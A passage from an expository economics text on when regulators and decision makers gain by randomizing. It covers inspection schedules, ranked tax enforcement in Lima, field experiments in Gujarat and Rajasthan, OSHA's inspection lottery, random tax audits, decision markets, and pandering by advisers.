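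- The agent may be able to clean up before a visit, as a student crams before an exam. If cleaning up is easy enough, the inspector should choose random dates even when the agent's job is to innovate.

### A holiday followed by a lottery

Inspectors often want to learn something as well as deter neglect. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects a firm and publishes what it finds. The firm's quality changes over time, partly by chance and partly in response to effort. The firm faces no fines, but its income depends on its reputation. The regulator should hold reviews at fixed dates if it cares mainly about information, and inspect at random with a constant rate if it cares mainly about incentives.

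The firm benefits from its work only once an inspection reveals the improvement, and by then some of the improvement has faded. Suppose improvements fade at a rate of 0.4 a year, the firm discounts at 0.1, and effort costs half of what it would be worth if the public saw the results immediately. The firm will then work only if the average of e^(−0.5T) is at least 0.5, where T is the time until the next inspection.

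| Schedule | Average time between inspections |
| --- | --- |
| Random, at a constant rate of 0.5 a year | 2.0 years |
| One year off, then 65% of firms inspected at once and the rest at random | 1.7 years |
| Fixed dates | 1.4 years |

Fixed dates require the most inspections because inspections have to be frequent enough to motivate the firm just after one, when the next is furthest away. Shortly before an inspection, the firm has much more incentive to work than it needs.

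The middle schedule has the form that Varas and colleagues find best when the regulator cares about both incentives and information. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from another visit, so it gives the firm a "holiday" of fixed length. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at a constant rate. The more the regulator values information, the closer the schedule should be to fixed dates.

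They suggest that this explains some familiar practices. Restaurants get surprise hygiene inspections because staff could easily clean the kitchen the night before an announced one. Aircraft get some checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, even though preventing crashes depends heavily on maintenance, because these checks are meant mainly to find faults in the aircraft and less to catch a negligent airline.

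Fixed dates also make it easier to check whether an overseer keeps its promise to inspect, since a missed visit is obvious at once. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) show that when a regulator relies on firms to report their own violations, it achieves the greatest possible compliance by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while a firm admits to a violation.

### Pursuing offenders in an announced order

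A tax office that already knows who hasn't paid doesn't need to inspect anyone, but it may lack the staff to collect from everyone. Suppose 100 people owe 1,000 each, and the office can seize the money from only ten of them. It offers to settle with anyone who pays 500, then seizes the full debt from ten of the remaining debtors, chosen at random. If everyone else settles, a lone holdout is certain to lose 1,000, so settling is better. If nobody else settles, a holdout has only a 10% chance of losing 1,000, so refusing is better. Everyone settling and everyone refusing are therefore both equilibria, and the lottery gives the office no way to choose between them.

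*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) replaces the lottery with a public list, and the office announces that it will pursue debtors in that order. The first ten are certain to lose 1,000 if they refuse, so they settle. The next ten can predict this and see that they are now at the front, so they settle too, and so on down the list. The office collects from all 100 debtors, although it can pursue only ten.

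The inspector with ten factories could deter only five because each visit takes a day even if the factory is complying. A threat to seize money uses up capacity only if the debtor refuses to pay, so the office can make the same threat to other debtors. This works only if the office can see who has complied before deciding whom to pursue, which the factory inspector can't do.

The argument also requires the last people on the list to reason through nine steps about everyone ahead of them, but laboratory subjects rarely manage more than two or three. Kapon and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the office threatens a small group with a deadline, then threatens new people as the first ones pay. Each person has to think only about the threat they face. The office ranks people by how much it expects to collect relative to the enforcement capacity they are likely to use.

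They tested this in 2021 with Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, on 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes. The district could garnish about 400 bank accounts a month. For half the debtors, it followed its usual practice of sending legal writs to most of them at once and later garnishing some accounts, mainly those of the largest debtors. In the other half, the 400 highest-ranked debtors at any time had an average of six weeks to pay before garnishment. The next 400 had 12 weeks, and the rest learned only that they might move up.

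Over five months, the new method raised 9.2% more revenue, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. The district garnished almost the same number of accounts in each half, 533 and 531, and sent far fewer notices and writs under the new method, so the gain didn't come from harsher enforcement.

The six-week threat made people much more likely to pay. The 12-week threat had only a small positive effect, and people in the lowest group became slightly less likely to pay. Announcing the order lets people at the back know that they are safe for now, which evidently led some of them not to pay.

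The theory also assumes that people pay as soon as it is in their interest, but many took weeks. The district could therefore reuse each threat only a few times, and it threatened about twice as many people as it could have garnished. But so many people paid that it used only about half of its capacity for garnishments. The district later adopted a simpler version, with two rounds of threats to 500 people each. Kapon and colleagues estimate that this version would raise revenue by 11.3%, with about a fifth more garnishments.

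This is strong evidence that a ranked list can beat vague threats to everyone, but weaker evidence against lotteries, because the district's usual method wasn't a lottery. The district had also refused to grant tax amnesties for two years, which made its threats easier to believe than those of many other governments.

### When surprise is worth having

Surprise is most valuable when people can change their behavior faster than the inspector can respond. A factory can stop dumping for a day and a restaurant can scrub its kitchen overnight, but a founder who has been idle for a year can't quickly produce a year's work. Surprise is less useful when the overseer can see violations without inspecting, as the tax office can, or mainly wants to know whether something has worn out.

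Even where surprise is useful, the inspector needs enough visits to reach the deterrence threshold for everyone in the draw. An inspector with too few visits should shorten the list, unless violations would then move to the places left off. In that case, it needs more visits or a lower threshold. The heavier penalty of 18 halves the threshold, so the single inspector could deter all ten with the same lottery that deterred none under the lighter penalty.

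## How do random and targeted inspections compare in the field?

In targeted inspection, an overseer uses what it knows about people to inspect those it thinks most likely to violate a rule or do harm. Choosing by lottery means using less of that knowledge. Two large experiments in India tested inspections chosen partly at random, and their results seem to conflict. In Gujarat, random visits to factories achieved little. In Rajasthan, police checkpoints that moved at random prevented more accidents than checkpoints that stayed in the best place.

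### Random visits to factories in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants. It can order polluters to close, but it has too few staff to visit as often as its own rules require. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the board on 960 small and medium-sized plants in industries with a high potential to pollute. Half of the plants were inspected as before, and the other half also received extra visits at random times between 2009 and 2011.

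An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), describes the lottery. Each plant in the second group was due one extra visit at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. New inspection teams received a random list of these plants every morning. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which reports came from which group.

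| | Usual visits only | Usual and random visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants found above five times a pollution limit in the first year | 33 | 35 |
| Pollution readings within the limit at the end | 61% | about 65% |

The extra visits came to nearly 900 a year, yet the board found only two additional extreme polluters in the group that received them. Compliance rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Average pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly close to the limit already. The board keeps its harshest penalties for plants that pollute at least five times as much as a limit allows, so the random visits produced many more warnings but no clear increase in closures.

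The experiment changed both the number of visits and the way the board chose them. No group of plants received extra visits that the board could direct as it liked, so the experiment alone can't show whether additional targeted visits would have done better. Duflo and colleagues use a model to address that question. In the model, the board sees an imperfect signal of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors accordingly. A plant runs its pollution controls if the penalties it expects to avoid exceed the cost of running them.

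According to the model, half of the plants get less than one visit a year, while those that look dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, visits that the board directs reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The 2014 version used a different model and measured how much an inspection cost the plant in penalties and new equipment. By that measure, an average visit cost the plant about twice as much in the group without random visits as in the group with them. The direction of the result therefore seems more certain than the exact ratio.

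There is also direct evidence that the board can identify heavy polluters. At the end of the experiment, independent teams measured each plant's pollution and didn't tell the board what they found. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that over the next year the board made about 0.67 more visits to plants above five times the limit than to plants within it, compared with an average of 1.4 visits. The difference remained after allowing for the board's own most recent readings, so its staff evidently knew things that weren't in their laboratory results.

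But the supplement's estimates imply that the board's signal captures only about 2% of the variation in pollution that the model's other factors leave unexplained. It is not obvious how such poor information could make visits three times as effective.

Part of the answer may be that the board concentrates its visits on a few plants. In the model, a plant that expects ten visits a year has much more reason to run its equipment than one that expects one or two, even if the board chose it for a bad reason. The supplement's simulations fit this explanation. The less the board knows, the more its best plan concentrates visits on the few plants that look worst. With better information, the plan spreads visits out, because the board can also target plants that are only moderately dirty but cheap to clean up.

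The study probably understates how well random visits could perform relative to targeted ones, for two reasons. First, nobody told the plants that they would receive more visits, and in 2010 they noticed less than half of the increase. A board that publicly promised frequent random visits might have deterred more pollution. Second, the model assumes that a plant can't change the signal the board uses to target it. If plants learned to fake a clean signal, targeting would lose some of its advantage.

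### Moving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers in Rajasthan had a much easier way to avoid inspection, which was to take another road. Banerjee and colleagues worked with the state's police on a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011, covering the areas of 223 police stations. Each station's chief first named the three best places to catch drunk drivers and ranked them. A lottery then divided the stations into three groups:

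- 76 stations held no checkpoints as part of the campaign.
- 75 held theirs at the top-ranked place whenever possible, on the day of the week that the chief thought best.
- 72 moved theirs among the three places on random days.

The stations assigned checkpoints were supposed to hold one to three a week, from 7 to 10 in the evening, for one to three months, and they carried out about 63% of them. Such checks were almost unknown before the campaign and remained so at the other stations, where surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they visited.

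Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the campaign and the following 90 days. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to the rotating checkpoints, but its text and tables give them as averages for both kinds of checkpoint. The rotating checkpoints alone had a larger effect than these averages. In the table, an asterisk marks changes that are significant at the 5% level.

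| | Checkpoints at the best place | Rotating checkpoints | p-value for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night accidents | −8% | −35%* | 0.01 |
| Night deaths | −22% | −36% | 0.49 |
| Daytime accidents | −2% | +6% | 0.17 |

Rotating checkpoints clearly prevented more night accidents, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. Deaths fell in both groups, but neither fall is significant at the 5% level, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A typical station had only about one night death every two months, which makes the effect hard to measure.

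Most accidents happen during the day, so even a 6% daytime rise, if it was real, would have canceled nearly half of the reduction at night. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that some people, drunk or sober, may have started traveling earlier to avoid the checkpoints. They registered the trial only in 2017, years after the fieldwork, so the registration can't show which comparisons they had planned in advance.

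The number of drunk drivers caught helps to explain why the fixed checkpoints did worse. The average catch at a fixed checkpoint was around 1.3, and it fell by about 0.1 each week, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints hardly changed. Fixed checkpoints also caught fewer drunk drivers per night when police ran them more often, which suggests that drivers were learning where the police would be.

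Soon after the campaign, stations in all three groups held one last checkpoint at the second-ranked place. Compared with areas without a campaign, police there caught 32% fewer drivers in the areas with fixed checkpoints, although this difference could be chance, and 63% fewer in the areas with rotating checkpoints. If fixed checkpoints had simply moved drivers to the next road, police in those areas should have caught more of them there than in areas without a campaign.

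Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which drivers start with a guess about the risk on each road and update it from experience. Drivers who meet the police on the main road think the second road is probably risky too. They already expect little checking on the third, and when they try it and find no police, they keep using it. This is plausible, but the paper has no counts of drunk drivers on the third road in those areas, so their return to it is an inference from the model.

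Rotation also isn't always the best plan, according to the model. Suppose a station can hold 20 checkpoints in 120 days. If drivers start with the beliefs estimated for Rajasthan, the station should spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold only eight on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 67%. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about how the police operate, it should hold all 20 within 20 days, with 18 on the main road, which would cut drunk driving by 97%. Drivers who met the police on the main road would then know that the campaign had begun and that the other roads carried some risk too. The other two checkpoints are needed because without them drivers would know that those roads were safe.

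These percentages depend on imprecise estimates. For example, the estimated cost to a driver of meeting the police has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. The model also extrapolates from people who had hardly ever seen a checkpoint to people who know the police's habits well. It gives good reason to doubt that Rajasthan's best plan would suit a city with years of regular checks, but it is weaker evidence about what that city should do instead.

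### Why the results differ

The Rajasthan police lost very little by randomizing where they put checkpoints. At the stations without checkpoints, the third-ranked location had only about 6% less traffic than the first. The rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more drunk drivers than the fixed ones, though that difference could be chance. The choice of target mattered much more in Gujarat, where a few plants were far dirtier than the rest and faced much heavier penalties. The board already knew roughly which plants these were, while a random visit usually went to a plant where it could change little.

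The overseer's knowledge also stayed useful for longer in Gujarat. A factory can't move to avoid an inspection, and a plant that was dirty last year is likely to be dirty this year. A police chief may know exactly where people drive drunk on the first night of a campaign, but that knowledge goes out of date within weeks because the campaign leads drivers to take other roads.

The two lotteries also drew from different pools. In Rajasthan, the police used their knowledge to pick three promising places and then chose among them by lottery. In Gujarat, the random visits went to every plant in the group, including those the board saw little reason to visit. The Rajasthan results therefore support randomizing within a well-chosen shortlist when people can learn where checkpoints are and move elsewhere, but they don't support placing checkpoints on roads picked at random from a map.

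Finally, the studies counted different things. Rajasthan's figures cover all the accidents in each station's area, so they reflect the behavior of people who stayed sober because a friend had met the police. The Gujarat experiment compared individual plants and measured the effect of random visits only at the plants assigned to receive them. If the visits also frightened other plants in the same town into complying, the experiment would miss that effect, and if those plants were in the comparison group, their compliance would make the visits look less effective.

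### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) combined a shortlist and a lottery in Site-Specific Targeting, an inspection program that ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year it asked tens of thousands of workplaces in hazardous industries to report their injuries. As Johnson and colleagues' online appendix explains, OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its primary list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software drew that many at random. Offices that finished the primary list moved on to the secondary one.

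OSHA used the lottery because it had too few inspectors, but the lottery also created an experiment in which the workplaces picked and those passed over differed only by chance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the two groups using the lists from 2001 to 2010. They found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep someone away from work) over five years, a reduction of 9%.

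The analysis specified in advance gave a smaller figure. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the foundation that funded the study, reports that being drawn for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Only about 80% of the workplaces drawn were inspected, and for those the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries each. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

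The 4% is probably too low, because within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the draw. A crude correction divides the 3% by the gap between the two inspection rates, 0.80 − 0.24, and gives about 5%, still well below 9%. Inspections seem to prevent injuries, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the analysis. Even on the lower estimate, they look like good value for OSHA. An inspection cost it about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on that estimate and $1,400 on the higher one. Neither amount includes what employers spent to make their workplaces safer.

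The same researchers had found similar benefits in California. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel report that in their 2012 study, injury rates fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% after random inspections. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), the California study detected no harm to the businesses' survival, payroll or employment.

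Comparing the workplaces drawn for inspection with those passed over measures how an inspection affects the workplace that receives it, but not how much the possibility of inspection deters everyone. If fear of OSHA cut injuries by 5% at every workplace on the list, both groups would benefit equally, so the effect wouldn't show up in the comparison. In this program the effect may have been small anyway, because OSHA told workplaces they were on the list only when an inspector arrived. A program that announced its lists might deter more, but comparing workplaces within a list still wouldn't measure that.

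A workplace may have a high injury rate because it is dangerous or because it had an unlucky year, and an inspection may achieve little even at a dangerous one. Johnson and colleagues trained machine-learning models to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent at each workplace. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Selecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Over the decade, better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers from injury, with social benefits of nearly $1 billion.

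These figures come from simulations, since OSHA never used the models. To check whether the results depended on hindsight, the researchers trained models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those from 2007 to 2010. The results were similar. However, this test doesn't show how workplaces would behave under a new rule. Employers who discovered what the models looked for might change their behavior, or merely change what they report.

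To learn where inspections work best, the researchers needed similar workplaces, some inspected and some not, and OSHA's lottery supplied them. If OSHA had always inspected the workplaces that worried its officials most, the uninspected ones would have been safer from the start, and inspections could have seemed to cause injuries. So the lottery partly made up for its drawbacks by producing the evidence needed to improve on it. But that evidence covers only workplaces on the lists, so it can't show whether inspectors would have done more good at a workplace that had never reported a high injury rate.

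Employers reported their own injuries to OSHA, so the easiest way off its list for targeted inspections was to hide some. OSHA therefore audited a random sample of the reports against the workplaces' injury logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate reports. It also put some workplaces on the list for failing to respond or reporting suspiciously few injuries. Targeting relies on information that people may have a reason to falsify, and random audits can protect that information at a lower cost than random inspections across all workplaces.

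### What random tax audits are for

A tax office that audits only the returns its formula flags can't easily tell when the formula has gone out of date, as the IRS's did during its decade without random audits.

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 returns and can audit 500. The returns include 1,000 from cash businesses, which owe an average of 800 more than they declared, and 500 from people who sell goods online, who owe 2,000 more. The other 8,500 are honest. The office chooses whom to audit with a formula trained before online selling became common, so it audits only cash businesses and collects 500 × 800 = 400,000 a year. The formula seems to be working, because everyone the office audits belongs to a group that underpays.

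Suppose the office moves 50 of its audits to a random sample of the 9,000 returns that the formula does not select. On average, about three of those 50 returns will be from online sellers.

| | Audits of cash businesses | Random audits of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 450 | 50 |
| Average collected per audit | 800 | 111 |
| Total collected | 360,000 | about 5,600 |

Each random audit brings in about a seventh as much as a targeted one, so anyone who judged audits by revenue would abolish the random ones. Randomization costs the office about 34,000 a year, or just under 9% of its audit revenue. This is the difference between what the 50 random audits collect and what they would have collected from cash businesses.

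In return, the office has a 94% chance of auditing at least one online seller in the first year. Once it has audited enough of them to recognize the pattern, it can switch its 450 targeted audits from cash businesses to online sellers and collect an extra 540,000 a year. This assumes that the sellers don't react. If they start paying what they owe, the office gains more, because it collects the tax without an audit. If they find another way to hide their income, the office has to search again, like the Rajasthan police.

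The random audits also let the office measure how much tax goes unpaid. The true total in the example is 1.8 million. If the office audited only cash businesses, it would estimate 8 million by assuming everyone else was like them, or 0.8 million by assuming everyone else was honest. The random sample covers 50 of the other 9,000 returns, so each represents 180. Multiplying the unpaid tax found on each by 180, then adding the estimate for cash businesses, gives the right total on average.

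But a sample of 50 is too small to do this well. Each online seller in the sample adds 2,000 × 180 = 360,000 to the estimate, so finding four instead of two would raise the total by 720,000. A few dozen random audits can reveal a problem the formula missed, but measuring its size takes many more. This helps explain why the IRS's random program examines thousands of returns.

The sample does little to deter anyone, because a person outside the targeted group has only a 1 in 180 chance of being audited (about 0.6%), far below the factory's 20% threshold. The office should therefore judge these 50 audits by what it learns from them.

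An office can divide audits between the formula and chance in several ways. OSHA's method, a lottery within a shortlist, wastes few inspections and shows how well inspections work on the people who most need them, but it examines no one outside the list. A small random sample of everyone else costs more per violation found, but it can reveal that the list is wrong. The office can also give every return some chance of an audit and raise that chance with the formula's score. It must then record the probability for each return, because a return with a 2% chance represents 50 like it, while one with a 50% chance represents two.

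## Why would a decision maker reject advice that it believes?

The tax office could learn what its formula missed only by auditing returns that the formula ignored. Similarly, a company sees how its chosen project turns out but never how the rejected ones would have, so it can't check what its advisers said about those. This is one reason to act against even convincing advice now and then. Another reason arises when the adviser wants a project approved more than the company does.

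### Forecasts that nobody can check

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. It wants to know each option's chance of making a profit, and it pays experts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who gave probability p to the outcome that occurred, and 1 − p to the other, scores

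2p − p² − (1 − p)².

An expert who believes that the chance of profit is q but reports r expects to score 2(r − q)² less than by reporting q. That penalty is zero only when r = q, so the honest forecast is the single best choice and the rule is strictly proper. A flat fee of $5 is proper only in a weaker sense, because the expert earns the same amount whatever they report.

In a decision market, experts take turns forecasting the result of each option, and the company uses the final forecasts to choose. Each expert receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one before it, so the market pays only for improvements. Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, suggested canceling payments on the options the company doesn't choose.

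Suppose the market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pick whichever option looks more likely to make a profit.

If the expert is honest, the company picks wind. The expert didn't change the forecast for wind, so the payment is zero. But the expert could instead correct the solar forecast and claim that wind has no chance at all. The company then picks solar, and the expert expects to earn

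2(2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9.

The expert faces no penalty for the false forecast about wind because nobody will compare it with an outcome. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of the 2/5 it could have had.

The problem remains even if experts aren't paid for improvements. A lone expert paid only the forecast's score expects 5/9 (about 0.56) from an honest forecast about solar and 0.52 from one about wind. This expert would also prefer that the company choose solar, because its probable failure is easier to forecast than wind's outcome, which is closer to even odds.

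Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. They showed that if a company's choice follows mechanically from the forecasts, no scoring rule can make it strictly best for a lone expert to be honest about every option. They also showed that no scoring rule gives traders the right incentives in a decision market that always picks the best-looking option. They left open whether a company that chose partly at random could do better.

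### Why every option needs a chance

A decision rule turns the final forecasts into a probability of choosing each option. It has full support if every option gets a positive probability, whatever the forecasts are. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly the best strategy only if its decision rule has full support.

To prove this, suppose the rule lacks full support, so that after some set of final forecasts the company is certain not to choose wind. Suppose also that the market ends with those forecasts, and that two experts agree about solar but disagree about wind.

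1. The company will choose solar, so wind's prospects can't affect what either expert earns. Any given report therefore has the same expected payment for both of them.
2. It follows that a report that is best for one expert is also best for the other.
3. Their honest reports differ, because they disagree about wind. Honesty therefore can't be the only best choice for both.

This argument holds for every payment formula, however clever. The theorem still allows schemes, such as the flat fee, that give experts no reason to lie but no strict reason to be honest.

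The proof also assumes that an expert's report can differ from the final forecasts, as it can when other traders come later. When there is only one expert, the report is the final forecast, and there is a small exception. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives an example in which the company chooses each option with a probability proportional to its reported chance of profit. An option reported to have no chance of profit is then never chosen, yet a suitable scoring rule still makes honesty strictly best. But Chen and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that a tiny change to the forecast is always enough to give the excluded option some chance of being chosen.

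Full support is necessary but not enough. If the company chooses the better-looking option 95% of the time and the worse-looking one 5% of the time, the expert in the example still gains by lying, because the lie makes the company far more likely to choose solar and pay for the correction.

The solution is to divide the score by the probability of the option that the company ended up choosing. Let rₐ be the probability of choosing option a, and let sₐ be the score that the expert expects for the forecast about it. The expected payment is the sum over all options of

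rₐ × (sₐ / rₐ) = sₐ.

The odds cancel out, so the expert expects the same total as if the company were going to try every option and pay for each forecast separately. The expert therefore has nothing to gain by steering the decision. In 2011, Chen and Kash worked out all the scoring rules that make a lone expert honest, and *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the approach to markets the same year.

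The table gives the expected payment of the expert who thinks solar's chance is 1/3, under three arrangements.

| How the company chooses and pays | Expert is honest | Expert says wind has no chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the better-looking option, ordinary score | 0 | 0.22 |
| The better-looking option 95% of the time, ordinary score | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| The better-looking option 95% of the time, score divided by the odds | 0.22 | −0.10 |

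In the last row, the expert can expect to lose by giving a false forecast about wind. The company would build wind only 5% of the time after such a forecast, but when it did, the expert's penalty would be 20 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and weighting the graded one in inverse proportion to that chance. The tax office weighted its audits for the same reason, counting a return with a 2% chance of an audit as 50 returns.

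### A small loss and a large payment

If the forecasts are right, choosing solar 5% of the time lowers the company's overall chance of profit by

0.05 × (2/5 − 1/3) ≈ 0.003.

If a profitable investment is worth $10 million more than an unprofitable one, that is an average loss of about $33,000. The company can make this loss as small as it likes by choosing solar less often. But the less often it chooses solar, the more it has to multiply solar's score: by 20 if it chooses solar 5% of the time, and by 100 if it chooses solar 1% of the time.

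Before any multiplication, the honest expert's payment for correcting the solar forecast is 2/3 if solar makes a loss and −2/3 if it makes a profit. The next table shows how multiplication changes that amount.

| Chance of choosing solar | Reduction in the chance of profit | Score multiplied by | Expert wins or owes if the company chooses solar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.033 | 2 | 1.3 |
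| 20% | 0.013 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 0.0007 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.00007 | 1,000 | 667 |

A smaller chance for solar makes the payments more extreme, but the advice costs the same on average, because the expert's expected payment is 2/9 in every row. If each point is worth $1,000 and the chance of solar is 5%, the expert estimates a 95% chance of earning nothing, one chance in 30 of winning $13,333 and one chance in 60 of owing that amount.

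The 2011 paper on markets proves that the company's worst-case payment has no upper limit as the probability of an option approaches zero. A budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each option, equal to the largest possible payment before multiplication divided by the budget. With $10,000 to spend, the company would have to choose solar at least 6.7% of the time. It can give the remaining probability to the option it likes best. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that moves this risk from the company to a third party who doesn't mind bearing it.

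The experts also bear risk, which the theory mostly ignores because it assumes that they care only about their average payment. An expert who dislikes risk might say nothing about solar rather than accept a 1 in 60 chance of owing $13,333, and the company would need a way to collect the money. The theory also assumes that experts consider one forecast at a time. An expert who can trade repeatedly might mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later, which is also a problem in ordinary prediction markets.

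A company that couldn't afford large payments could choose more evenly between its options. In Chen and Kash's example for a single expert, the payment is never more than 2, but the company builds solar 45% of the time. Its chance of profit falls by 0.03, about nine times as much as with the 5% rule.

### Once the forecasts are in

After the market closes, the company knows that wind is the better choice and already has all the information the experts can give. The only reason left to build solar is to keep a promise. Before the draw, the promise costs the company an average of $33,000. If the draw picks solar, keeping it costs about $667,000, because the chance of profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

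The 2011 paper illustrates this with a manager who uses a market to predict which of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. To keep the traders honest, the manager must sometimes hire the one they expect to be slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior" and think decision markets will probably need a more believable design before anyone uses them in practice. Hanson's proposal to reject about 5% of accepted changes at random would require a similar sacrifice.

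The company's promise is easier to make than an inspector's in one respect. While the inspector has to name a rate and stick to it, the company can wait for the final forecasts and then choose any odds that give every option some chance of being chosen, as long as it divides the scores by those odds. Chen and colleagues remark that the experts don't need to know the odds, only to believe that the company will score them properly.

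However, that belief has to be very strong. Suppose the expert suspects that the company will quietly build whichever option looks better and pretend that the draw picked it. The expert is then tempted to report wind's chance as just under 1/3, which is enough to make solar look better. If the company obeys the draw, the expert loses only 2(2/5 − 1/3)², or about 0.009, by lying. If the company ignores the draw, the lie gains the expert about 0.23. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if the expert is more than 96% sure that the company will obey.

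A public draw like Colorado's would provide much of that assurance, because everyone knows the options in advance and can see what the company builds. The company would still be tempted to break its promise openly, most of all when it makes the decision only once.

Some designs try to avoid the sacrifice. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against proxies instead of outcomes, and Chen and colleagues suggest asking one expert for a recommendation and paying that expert a share of the profit.

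### An adviser who wants a yes

So far, the experts have cared only about their payments, not about what the company builds. Many advisers instead care about the decision and aren't paid for accuracy. A chief executive who brings investment proposals to the board, for example, may simply want the money spent. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about which project is better but, unlike the decision maker, gets nothing if both are rejected.

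In their example, a risky project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and a steady one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Only the chief executive knows the true values. The board can also keep the money, which is worth, say, 5.25 to the board and nothing to the chief executive.

If the chief executive always recommended the better project, the board could infer that the risky project was worth 7 whenever he recommended it. When he recommended the steady one, the board would know only that it was worth 4 or 6, or 5 on average, and would rather keep the money. But if the board always rejected the steady project, the chief executive would always recommend the risky one, even when it was worth 1. The board would then learn nothing from his recommendations, so it would reject them all.

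The board can solve this problem without any promises by accepting every recommendation of the risky project and a quarter of those for the steady one. The chief executive then behaves as follows in the four equally likely cases.

| Risky project | Steady project | What the chief executive recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 | risky |
| 7 | 6 | risky |
| 1 | 6 | steady, for an expected gain of 6/4 = 1.5 rather than 1 |
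| 1 | 4 | either one, since both are worth 1 to the chief executive |

In the last case, the chief executive recommends the risky project 40% of the time, although both sides would be better off with the steady one. Che and colleagues call this pandering. It makes a recommendation of the steady project more convincing, because fewer of these recommendations now come when the project is worth only 4. Its average value when recommended rises from 5 to

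(6 + 0.6 × 4) / 1.6 = 5.25,

which is exactly what the board gets by keeping the money. The board is therefore willing to accept some of these recommendations and reject others.

The chief executive panders toward the risky project, even though the steady one is worth more on average (5 compared with 4), because the risky project looks better once someone who knows both has picked it over the other. It then looks to be worth 7, while the steady project would look to be worth 5 if it were picked. Che and colleagues apply the same logic to academic hiring. If a committee wants to fill a post and the dean would sometimes rather save the money, the committee will recommend a candidate from a less prestigious school only if that person is much better than the rival from a famous one. This bias can help the candidate from the less prestigious school, because a dean who expected the committee to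 be even-handed might never approve such a recommendation.

Pandering also means that the board can do worse when keeping the money becomes more valuable. As that value rises from 5 to 5.5, the chief executive has to pander more to make the steady project acceptable, and the board's average result falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, no amount of pandering works, and the board ignores the advice.

### What a promise adds

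If the board can bind itself to the same odds, accepting every recommendation of the risky project and a quarter, or very slightly more, of those for the steady one, the chief executive can recommend the better project every time. Pandering was necessary only to make the board willing to accept the steady project, and a board bound by its promise accepts a quarter of those recommendations whether or not it wants to.

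The board gains by promising the odds it would have used anyway, because its promise stops the pandering, just as the factory inspector's promise stopped the dumping.

The board rejects three quarters of the recommendations for the steady project, although it believes the chief executive that this is the better of the two. Those rejections are easy to carry out, because the project is worth 5 on average and the money is worth 5.25. The acceptances are harder, because each loses the board 0.25 on average. They happen an eighth of the time, so the price of randomization is about 0.03. The board with the die had the opposite problem, since it regretted its random rejections.

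The table compares the board's average results when it makes no promise, when it lets the chief executive decide, and when it commits to the lottery.

| Value of keeping the money | No promise | Chief executive decides | Committed lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.25 | 5.70 | 6.00 | 6.09 |
| 5.50 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 6.19 |
| 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.38 |
| 6.60 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 6.60 |

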